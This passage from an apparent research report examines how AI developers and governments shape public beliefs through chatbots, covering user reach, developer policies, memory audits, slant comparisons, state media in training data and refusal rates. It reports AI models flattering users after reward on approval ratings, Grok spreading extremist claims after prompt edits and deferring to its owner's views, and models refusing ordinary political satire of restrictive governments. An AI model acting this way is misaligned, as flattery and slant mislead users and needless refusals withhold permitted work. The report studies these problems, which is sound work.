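The 20 points for officials are a guess and may be too high. Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025), in *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, questioned 12 decision makers, including a senator who relies on interest groups to understand the issues before him. He checks their claims independently and asks them who disagrees. If a group leaves out a major objection, he tells it that he will discount its view. Officials like him would be hard to persuade with a one-sided briefing.

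If every person's belief counted equally, the chatbot would have about 6,700 times as much influence as the briefing. Equal weighting would be roughly right for an election, where each official has one vote like everyone else. But these officials are deciding on a release, and the briefing would have more influence if one official's belief counted for more than about 6,700 users' beliefs.

| Weight of one official's belief (one user's = 1) | Chatbot | Briefing |
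|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 30,000 |
| 6,667 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 30,000,000 |

A weight of 6,700 is low for a decision like this one. Even if the 300 officials as a group had no more say than the billion users as a group, each official's belief would count as much as the beliefs of 3.3 million users.

The comparison may be easier if each group is treated as a whole. After allowing for discretion and for the users who never ask, the chatbot moves its average user by 0.02 points, and the briefing moves the average official by 10. The chatbot therefore has more influence over the release only if its users together have more than 500 times as much say as the officials together. The number of users does not change this threshold, because when more people share the same total say, each has less.

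The figure of 500 depends heavily on its assumptions, though. If the briefing moved officials by 1 point instead of 20, the figure would fall to 25. If instead the release became a campaign issue and half of all users asked about it, the figure would fall to 40. With both changes, it would fall to 2, and the chatbot could plausibly have more influence.

### What the product leaves out

The product doesn't measure whether people could easily turn to another source. Prat addresses this in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*. He imagines a country of 20 million people with two television channels, each watched by 10 million. The first channel's viewers get no other news. Half of the second channel's viewers also read a newspaper, and the other half use three other sources. Prat calculates the fraction of each person's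 news that comes from each source, then averages it over the whole population. The first channel's "attention share" is 50% and the second's is 18.75%, although their audiences are the same size.

If some voters are naive and follow one of their sources at random, the largest share of votes a source can control is its attention share multiplied by the share of naive voters. Prat and Patrick Kennedy applied this to survey data from 2017. In each of 36 countries, at least one media organisation had an attention share of 8% or more. According to Columbia Business School, if a quarter of voters are naive, such an organisation could move 1% of the vote from one party to another, changing the gap between them by 2 points. People with low incomes or no college education tended to use fewer sources, so they may be easier to mislead.

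Independent sources are also easier to control when there are few of them. In a simple model that Prat describes, a government that wants to suppress a damaging story has to compensate every outlet for the scoop it gives up, so suppression costs more when there are more outlets.

Attention shares are harder to calculate for AI because, when a chatbot answers from a newspaper article, some of the attention belongs to the developer and some to the newspaper. Using several chatbots may not add much variety if they all rely on the same outlets. The Institute for Public Policy Research put 100 UK news questions to four AI products and found that they drew on a narrow range of well-known brands. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, used these results to calculate a standard index of market concentration for each product.

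People with the fewest other sources of information may also ask chatbots about politics the most. In Zu's data, political content appeared in 4.0% of conversations in authoritarian countries and 3.1% in democratic ones. The difference is small and might only reflect who can access a chatbot in authoritarian countries.

The product also leaves out how long an effect lasts. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a little over half of a chatbot's effect on views about immigration remained after five weeks, as did a similar share of a video's effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect was much smaller than at first but still detectable, while the human experts' effect was not detectable.

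Influence can last long after a conversation is forgotten if it gets into institutions or later models. For example, a briefing might lead to a licensing rule that stays in force for a decade, or a slanted answer might end up in the next model's training data. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* describes a similar effect in individuals, in which beliefs a person has taken from an AI system affect how she interprets later evidence. Forethought adds that people may go on trusting early, flawed AI tools after better ones appear. This suggests that the immediate effect of influence early in the transition understates its importance, but nobody has estimated by how much. One could multiply the product by the number of years an effect lasts, which would favour actors who write rules over those who only win arguments.

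### Whose beliefs matter most?

Forethought distinguishes raising the epistemic floor, by improving everyone's understanding, from raising the ceiling, by improving the understanding of the clearest thinkers. A chatbot that explained tariffs more accurately to millions of voters would raise the floor, while an AI system that helped the best forecasters predict the effects of a new model would raise the ceiling. Forethought leaves the question of when a good outcome depends on one or the other to later work.

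Decision makers may not be the clearest thinkers, so a higher ceiling helps only if they listen to those who are. In his 2024 essay on AI and epistemics, Finnveden wants to show frontier AI companies and governments how useful AI advice could be to them. They will probably have early access to the best models, so they could improve such advice faster than anyone else, and he particularly cares about their decisions being well informed. In terms of the measure, he gives their beliefs a very high decision weight.

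The democratic reply is that voters' beliefs constrain both groups, because ministers need votes and companies have to obey the laws elected politicians pass. Prat's essay summarises evidence that informed voters affect what politicians do. James Snyder and David Strömberg studied places such as Gary, Indiana, where people get their news from Chicago, in another state, and so hear less about their own representatives. They found that members of Congress whose districts get more coverage are less extreme and vote against their party leaders more often. In India between 1958 and 1992, the government gave more food aid and disaster relief to areas where more people read newspapers. In Brazil, voters were less likely to re-elect corrupt mayors in places with more radio coverage.

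In all of these cases, voters could see what a politician had done and respond at the next election. That works less well for a decision to release a dangerous model. Officials might make that decision in a few weeks, based on confidential evidence, and be unable to reverse it. Voters probably have more say over whether officials have the legal power to block a release.

How much weight to give the public also depends on what one thinks will go wrong. If the main danger is that well-meaning leaders make mistakes, as Finnveden's argument about unforced errors implies, informing the leaders is the most direct remedy. If the main danger is that leaders abuse their power, informing them better could make things worse, and the public could object only if it understood what was happening. Forethought raises the possibility that elites will keep an excellent understanding for themselves while deliberately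 leaving everyone else with a distorted one.

Finnveden's proposals partly address this. He wants access to good AI advice to spread quickly, and thinks it could be essential for companies, governments and opposition parties to get it at about the same time, so that they can check one another. A few hundred officials and executives probably have most of the influence over any single release, while the public has much more influence over the laws that govern releases than over any one of them.

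### Beliefs about the world and beliefs about AI

The worked example favors the chatbot because it counts every political answer. An answer about tariffs might change a vote, but it has little effect on whether officials release a model. If 1 in 100 political questions were about AI, and only those answers affected the release, the chatbot's score would fall from 200,000 to 2,000. The briefing would then have more influence if one official's belief counted for as much as the beliefs of more than about 67 users.

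It therefore makes sense to score each actor twice, once for beliefs about the world in general and once for beliefs about AI. A statistics agency may have a lot of influence over what people think about inflation and almost none over what they think about AI, while a small group that tests unreleased models might mainly influence beliefs about AI. The two kinds of influence also interact. Someone who believes that chatbots are reliable will probably check their answers less, whether the subject is tariffs or AI, so an actor that shapes beliefs about AI can indirectly increase or reduce a developer's influence over beliefs about other subjects.

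### Intended and unintended influence

Influence can be deliberate or a side effect of decisions made for other reasons, and Forethought treats these as two ends of a spectrum. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* found that the amount of detail and confidence in an AI answer can affect both which position people take and how strongly they hold it. A developer might choose a confident style because customers like it, and so influence their beliefs without intending to.

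Low discretion limits what an actor can do on purpose, because laws, rivals and staff may stand in the way, but it does much less to limit an accidental slant that nobody has noticed. If the slant in the worked example were accidental, it would make sense to set the chatbot's discretion to 1, which would raise its score from 200,000 to 800,000. For the chatbot to match the briefing, its users would then need 125 times as much say as the officials, rather than 500 times.

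An actor can therefore have a large effect on what people believe but little power to make them believe what it wants. Prat's index measures only that power, which is what matters for assessing the risk of deliberate manipulation. Explaining why a population came to believe something false also requires considering effects that no actor intended.

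## Which AI developers have the most influence, and through which decisions?

OpenAI and Google probably influence people's beliefs more than any other AI developers do, because so many people get answers from them. Some of their rivals have other advantages. Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) control large social networks, Anthropic and Microsoft do much of their business with organisations, and Chinese developers publish models that anyone can build into a product. Each developer's ability to change what its users read depends on a handful of internal decisions, some of which researchers have studied much better than others.

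### Who reaches the most people

ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported a similar number for Google's app in October, but that number counts monthly users. ChatGPT's regular audience is therefore probably larger, though Gemini is catching up, at least in the United States. Rijo cites estimates from the measurement company Comscore that ChatGPT's share of American prompts to seven AI assistants fell from 70% in January to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not disclose how many people it tracked.

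Google also reaches people through search. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) told investors that AI Mode, which answers searches conversationally, had passed 1 billion monthly users, and that Google had merged it with AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results. *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) describes ordinary search as becoming part of the same product. The Ohio voter could therefore get Google's answer about tariffs without choosing to consult an AI system. If she scrolled down to check that answer against other pages, Google would have ranked those pages too.

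The table shows these figures beside Pew's February survey of American adults. The figure for Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, comes from a company filing described in EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). The Meta AI figure comes from a statement by Mark Zuckerberg in May 2025.

| Developer | US adults who use its chatbot | Users worldwide | Search engine or social feed |
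|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 44% | over 1 billion a week | none of comparable size |
| Google | 24% | over 1 billion a month | Google Search, YouTube |
| Microsoft | 17% | – | Bing, LinkedIn |
| Meta | 14% | 1 billion a month (2025) | Facebook, Instagram |
| SpaceXAI | 8% | 117 million a month | X |
| Anthropic | 6% | – | none |

Meta's billion AI users probably include many people who tapped an AI button in WhatsApp or Instagram and would not call themselves users. For now, Meta's feeds have more influence than its AI. Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that an average of 3.64 billion people use Meta's apps every day, while a little over 10 million in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the AI agent Meta launched in August. Meta could show its AI answers to the people who use its apps whenever it chose to.

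Grok's audience is much smaller than ChatGPT's. If American users of the two asked questions equally often, Grok would have to change each user's beliefs about 5.5 times as much to have the same total effect. This comparison leaves out Grok's public replies to posts on X, an unusual feature that means thousands of people may read an answer one person requested.

In China, ByteDance resembles Meta in owning both a媒体 platform, the video app Douyin, and Doubao, one of the country's most popular chatbots. DeepSeek has more users abroad. Microsoft, a competitor, estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 43% of the chatbot market in Russia and about half in Belarus and Cuba, where American products are often unavailable.

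People also read AI-written text without using any AI product. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI writes all or part of about 9% of US news articles. If a newsroom uses a developer's model, the developer can reach readers who have never heard of it.

### Companies and governments

A developer with few users can still have a lot of influence if those users make important decisions. A civil servant might well use a chatbot to help write a ministry briefing like the one in the worked example, which treated the chatbot and the briefing as competing sources. The developer's choices about emphasis could then reach all 300 officials in a document issued in the ministry's name.

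The large American developers all sell to organizations. Pichai told investors that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100 use Gemini Enterprise, and CTV News quotes OpenAI's claim to reach more than 2 million businesses. A company can count as a user if only one department subscribes, so spending may be a better guide. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on language models, ahead of OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. In 2025 all three and xAI offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for a dollar or less per agency, which suggests they cared more about getting into government than about revenue.

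Microsoft's Copilot assistant is built into Word, Outlook and Teams, where a great deal of official writing happens, but it has relied heavily on models from OpenAI and, more recently, Anthropic. Microsoft therefore decides on Copilot's system prompt and retrieval, while another company has done most of the post-training.

Most of this work is coding, summarising and drafting, and nobody seems to have measured well how much it changes what officials or executives believe. If the effect is substantial, Anthropic and Microsoft would rank higher in influence than they do by public user numbers. Developers also reach officials directly, through lobbying and what they disclose about their models.

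### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI revised its behaviour policy, the Model Spec, several times in 2025, and Anthropic published a new constitution, its equivalent policy, in January 2026. Both companies want their models to present the main views on contested political questions fairly, but not to treat the sides as equal where the evidence clearly favours one.

OpenAI tells its models never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, and it lists selective emphasis, omission and refusal to discuss controversial topics as ways of steering. Anthropic puts more emphasis on reticence. It says Claude should use neutral terms and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, and that Claude may decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one. If a user asked which party has the better tariff policy, either company's model would probably survey the arguments.

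The experiments make developers' rules on persuasion look weaker. OpenAI lets its models write persuasive political content for a general audience but forbids content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group. Hackenburg and colleagues found that information about the user made models only slightly more persuasive, so this rule mostly restricts a technique that adds little, though it may still prevent some nasty manipulation. Anthropic tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and treats reluctance to disclose an attempt at influence as a warning sign. That would rule out the hidden persuasion that Velez and colleagues tested. It would do much less to stop a model from openly presenting large numbers of factual claims, which was the most effective approach and also made models less accurate.

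Anthropic goes further than OpenAI in wanting its model, Claude, to encourage people to think for themselves rather than rely on it. Its reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. OpenAI frames the issue as the user's right to make decisions, and wants its models to help people choose according to their own values.

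By contrast, Microsoft's draft code of conduct ranks human control above capability and above finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026). Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Because these rules concern obedience to the people in charge, they offer voters little protection if those people want slanted answers. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

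Publishing a policy gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to, but it does not guarantee that the company's models will follow it. Training can also produce behaviour that nobody wanted. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with them excessively. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company began withdrawing the update within days, after users complained, but a subtler change in tone might have lasted much longer.

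### Whether to answer, and from which sources

The simplest decision is whether a model will discuss a subject at all. In 2024 Gemini refused most questions about elections. Nix (2026) reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all become more willing to answer by the 2026 midterms, and described a study that found nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) also found chatbots getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Lifting a refusal can increase a developer's political influence more than any change in wording, because a model that declines to answer has little chance to persuade.

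Commercial arrangements affect which sources a model draws on. The Institute for Public Policy Research tested UK news questions on ChatGPT, the country's most widely used chatbot. *The Guardian*, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, appeared as a source in almost six in ten answers. The BBC, Britain's most widely used news organisation, blocks OpenAI's software from its pages and did not appear. OpenAI probably had no political aim in this, but a reader who relied on ChatGPT would still have seen a different selection of British journalism from the one on television.

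Developers also decide the quality of the answers people get for free. Rijo reports that since 9 October, free Gemini accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three models they could use before. Weaker models tend to make more mistakes, so the people least able to pay are probably the most likely to be misinformed by accident.

### Advertising

OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT early in 2026. By August it was selling them at a rate of $1 billion a year, and they had reached more than 40 countries. OpenAI matches each advert to the current conversation and, depending on the user's country and settings, to their other activity in ChatGPT. It promises that adverts are labelled, stay separate from answers and do not influence them, and that advertisers cannot see private conversations. When it announced the plan in January, it also said it would keep adverts away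 from politics and health.

If OpenAI keeps these promises, a political party or an importers' association cannot buy a more favorable answer about tariffs. But advertising could affect answers even if no advertiser asks for it. A company that earns more when people talk for longer has a reason to make its model agreeable, and the GPT-4o episode suggests that training on user approval can easily produce such a model. OpenAI tells marketers that ChatGPT can help people "frame the decision, establish criteria, understand alternatives", and voters often want the same kind of help.

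Outsiders could test the central promise by sending the same questions from accounts with and without adverts, provided both accounts used the same model. Google may soon face the same problem, since Pichai says it will build the AI search experience first, "followed by monetization".

### What memory changes

The CITP audit is the best evidence on memory because it used the answers real people received in their own accounts. Most audits send questions through a programming interface, which leaves out the consumer product's instructions and everything it has stored about the user. The 160 participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, a browser extension sent ChatGPT questions that political scientists had chosen. The questions covered candidates' positions on issues, voting advice, local election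 news and the current administration, including one on how tariffs had affected the country.

ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so a difference between one answer with memory and one without could be chance. To account for this, the extension sent each question twice in each setting. The researchers measured the difference in slant between answers from different settings, then subtracted the difference between answers from the same setting. The result was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. The shift of 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party comes from a separate calculation that takes direction into account. The change in slant was largest for questions about news.

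Individual answers could move many times further than the average, as in two examples the researchers picked to illustrate the effect. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs asked whom to support for the Senate. The judges rated the answer −1.5 (favouring the Democrat) without memory and 0 with it. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the rating was 0 without memory and −3 with it, and the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate.

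The judges found two outright recommendations, both in answers with memory on, but two cases are too few to mean much. If memory made no difference, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that both came from answers with memory. Answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, as CITP reported, but the audit found no substantial difference in sources or tone overall. The remaining difference is in emphasis, which OpenAI's policy treats as a possible form of steering, although here the model seems to have been adapting to the user rather than following an agenda.

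The judges were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1. Both saw all four answers in random order, with no indication of which had used memory. A judge's slight general lean to the left or right would mostly cancel out, because each judge scored both kinds of answer. However, the audit would miss any form of slant that neither judge could detect.

The estimate probably understates personalisation in general. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often had access to some information about the user. Everyone also sent the same scripted questions, whereas real users reveal a good deal about their politics by how they phrase things. But the estimate could also be inflated, because people who agree to install a researcher's extension may use ChatGPT more than most and so have more stored in its memory. The audit covers one product over four days, and CITP describes the numbers as preliminary.

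It also measured the slant of answers, not their effect on beliefs. A shift of a tenth of a point would presumably change few minds. Because the shift moves Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, it gives neither party much of an advantage. The more plausible harm is that a Democrat and a Republican who ask about tariffs each become slightly surer of what they already thought.

### What happened when one company changed its instructions

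Changing a chatbot's instructions can quickly change what it tells the public, as happened at xAI in 2025. In February, users discovered that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee who had added it without approval.

On 14 May Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. A question about a baseball player's salary could get a paragraph on attacks against white farmers. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company fixed the prompt, began publishing its system prompts, and promised a review process and round-the-clock monitoring.

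These safeguards did not prevent a worse incident in July. After Musk complained that Grok relied too heavily on mainstream media, xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and apologised. The underlying model had not changed, and xAI attributed the behaviour to old instructions, active for 16 hours, that had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users.

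Later that month users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI explained that when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that it had none and looked for the company's or Musk's. Nobody seems to have told it to do this, so a prominent owner can apparently influence a model's answers without giving any instruction.

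The *New York Times* looked for subtler changes by putting 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, xAI's adjustments had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. The answers had moved to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues, which suggests that Musk could push Grok in a general direction but not precisely.

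The blatant changes to Grok in May and July ended within a day or two because users could see them at once. More gradual changes met much less resistance. The scandals also did xAI surprisingly little harm. Within a week of the Hitler posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Grok's monthly users rose from about 89 million at the end of 2025 to 117 million in March 2026. Users and journalists could get an embarrassing slant removed, but they did little to deter xAI from introducing another.

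### Whose answers are the most slanted?

Studies comparing developers rank them inconsistently, partly because they measure different things. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and Democrats often agreed with Republicans about this. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted and Google's the least. xAI's seemed the second most slanted, although Musk had promoted Grok as an alternative to left-leaning AI. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant.

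Anthropic published a different kind of test in November 2025. It used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as an essay for and an essay against the same policy, and Claude graded whether a model treated both equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, two Claude models scored 95% and 94%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Two rival models scored higher than Anthropic's own, which makes the results somewhat more credible even though Anthropic designed the test.

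xAI came out second most slanted in one comparison and second most even-handed in the other. The versions of Grok differed, and so did the question. A model can write equally good essays for both sides and still sound left-wing when someone asks it directly about abortion. Readers' judgements have a problem of their own, since an accurate answer will seem slanted to people who are wrong about the facts.

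OpenAI has estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If about 4% do, as in the data Zu analysed, up to one in every 400 political answers could be biased. The estimate also depends on OpenAI's threshold for bias, and an average shift as small as the one CITP found would probably fall below it.

These comparisons cover models that the developers have since replaced, and slant can change within months. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes how MIT researchers put more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, collecting over 16 million answers. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the answers were "sensitive to steering" and that the traits models associated with each candidate shifted over time.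 Another MIT team tracked chatbots during the 2026 midterms and considers it too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias, according to *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* (Hsu). For now there is no reliable ranking of current models by slant, and it would be unwise to choose a chatbot based on an old ranking.

### Chinese open-weight models

Chinese developers have more influence than their user counts suggest, because other companies run and adapt their models. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese open models received about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees found that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and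 are easy to customise. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the examples. The chairmen call this a security risk, warn that removing the models later would take years, and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

Whether such adoption affects beliefs depends on how the companies use the models. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that its customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Guests are unlikely to ask that agent about political topics such as Taiwan, and programmers who use Cursor mostly get code. The House report is evidence of wide commercial use, but it contains little evidence of how many Americans get political information from Chinese models. Adoption by a search engine, school or newspaper would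 affect beliefs more.

The political restrictions in these models have at least two layers. DeepSeek's own app sometimes began to answer a question about Tiananmen Square and then deleted the text, which suggests a filter outside the model. Such a filter disappears when another company runs the model on its own servers, but restrictions that come from training remain. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models and found that they repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison.

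Companies can remove much of this censorship by retraining a model. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. It reported that the model would now discuss them and reasoned about as well as before. Later, Can Rager and colleagues searched systematically for topics that models refuse to discuss. A smaller version of R1 1776 showed little of this censorship, but refusals in line with the Chinese government's position came back after compression, a routine step that makes a model cheaper to run. The retraining had apparently suppressed the restrictions without fully removing them.

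The same researchers examined a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. It also showed signs of Chinese censorship, even though Meta, an American company, had pretrained it. Restrictions can therefore survive adaptation and spread to models from other countries. Most companies that adapt a Chinese model for coding or customer service have little reason to look for these restrictions.

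### Does it matter which developer leads?

If all the leading models gave much the same answers, the choice between ChatGPT and Gemini would make little difference to public opinion. There is decent evidence that models resemble each other. Developers train them on overlapping text and use similar post-training methods. Liwei Jiang and colleagues found in 2025 that models from different companies gave strikingly similar responses even to open-ended requests. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the replies compared time to a river or a weaver.

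Models also tend to make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues analysed more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A voter who checks ChatGPT's answer against Gemini's may therefore become more confident than she should.

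This similarity gives us less reason to worry about which company has the most users, as long as none of them tries to steer its model. But it results from choices that each developer can change. In early 2025, Grok was similar enough to its rivals that Americans judged it to lean left, and a few lines of instructions were enough to make it behave very differently. A company with a billion users would affect far more people with a similar change than xAI did.

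Models also differ more on some subjects than on others. Chinese and American models diverge most on subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, and developers have disagreed about whether their models should discuss elections at all. On the tariff question, most of the leading models would probably describe the same few studies. To the extent that models agree because they were trained on the same text, anyone who can add enough of it may influence all of them at once.

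## How do governments influence AI answers through the text that models learn from?

Governments are among the few actors that can add large amounts of text to the material models learn from, and some can also remove text they dislike. In China, the Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts articles for newspapers to print, and copies spread across the websites from which developers collect training text. A model that learns from enough of these copies may describe the Chinese government more favourably, even if an American company trained it and no official ever contacted that company. Governments and political campaigns can also try to place pages where a chatbot will find them when it searches for information. There is fairly good evidence that state media affects answers through training, but researchers disagree about how well planting pages works.

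### From state newspapers into training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this route in six studies, five of them about China (*State media control influences large language models*, *Nature*, 2026). They first collected state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or curates and publishes through many outlets. Their collection had 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

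They then searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a public set of training text drawn from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, while documents about football and the weather stayed close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

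Developers do not disclose what data they train their commercial models on, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised state-coordinated media. They gave models such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of such media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. The models were probably trained on the state-coordinated phrases, but this alone does not show that the phrases affected any answers.

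To test that, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen little Chinese, on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news from the same dates on the same topics, or random web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, nearly 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's, where 50% would mean no change. The other texts had a smaller effect in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it is. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democratic country, but after the same number of random web pages it still called China autocratic.

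This is the only one of the six studies that shows state-coordinated text changing a model's answers. The comparison with other state-controlled news suggests that the scripts have an effect beyond that of ordinary Chinese reporting on the same events. The main doubt is whether the result applies to commercial models. A small model trained on little Chinese text may be more easily influenced than one trained on far more of it, and outsiders cannot tell how much a developer's filtering and post-training would reduce the effect.

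### The same question in two languages

In the Llama experiment, scripted news affected answers in Chinese most. It also affected answers in other languages, especially those that share some characters with Chinese, such as Japanese. If commercial models have learned from similar text, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

Governments influence AI answers through the text that models learn from. Waight and colleagues asked nine research assistants to compare pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one prompted in Chinese and one in English. The researchers had put both answers into one language and removed the labels. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, but chose it only about half the time on questions unrelated to China. The researchers then used AI judges to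 compare more models and found a bigger gap in larger ones. The judges rated the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to the government in 88.2% of comparisons for Claude Opus and 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. The pattern also held for questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The researchers changed only the language of the question, so these audits show that language affects the answer, but they cannot show that state media is the reason. Chinese text might favour China because many of its writers live there and like their country. But several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English, which is harder to explain by patriotism.

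The last study extended beyond China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourably models tended to describe its government in its main language than in English. For countries with the freest media, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly less favourable in the local one. This evidence is only correlational. Countries with free media also tend to be richer and have more text online, and developers may put more work into post-training in their languages.

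Waight and colleagues accept that the results of each study could have other explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six studies together. This argument is persuasive for China, because the experiment, the memorised phrases and the audits all support it. For the other countries, the argument depends on the correlation and on their resemblance to China.

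The original audits date from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, has since described a replication on current models in which the main results held. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Every current model the team tested still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed far more of the state media phrases, though larger models tend to memorise more of everything. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine models in both languages, and in English it used official expressions such as "whole-process people's democracy". DeepSeek has to follow Chinese rules on content, so its training text may be only part of the reason.

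These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable than another, not how much more favourable it was or whether it changed anyone's mind. The closest evidence on persuasion is still Velez and colleagues' experiment, in which slanted answers about social media modestly shifted attitudes.

Developers could close the language gap by having models translate each question into English before answering. Waight and colleagues say this would hide a symptom, because the state's text would still be in the training data. They are right, but people who ask about Xi Jinping in Chinese would probably get less slanted answers than they do now.

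### Why do models refuse to criticise some governments?

A government also benefits if a model refuses to help people criticise it. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six developers for such refusals. The Board rules on Meta's content decisions and is funded by a trust that holds Meta's money, but Meta had no role in the research.

In March 2026 the Board sent each model seven kinds of request about the authorities in ten places. It asked for a protest flyer, a satirical limerick, an argument justifying violence and a limerick depicting or endorsing violence. It also asked for yes-or-no opinions on whether the authorities had done a good job, whether to support them and whether there were good reasons to protest against them. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising those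 in power, and five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) do not. The Board made every request in English, from an Australian internet address, and repeated it five times.

The models refused to write the flyer or the ordinary limerick 34% of the time for the restrictive governments and 14% of the time for the permissive ones. After allowing for differences between models and places, the Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were about nine times as high for restrictive governments. This estimate is uncertain because there were only ten places, and anything from about three to 27 times would fit the data. Refusals of the other requests did not differ significantly between the two groups. Models declined 41% of requests for opinions in both groups and more than 90% of requests involving violence.

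The models also varied widely around the average. The table covers the eight models whose rates the Board gives in full, and shows how often each refused to write the flyer or the ordinary limerick.

| Model | Permissive governments | Restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
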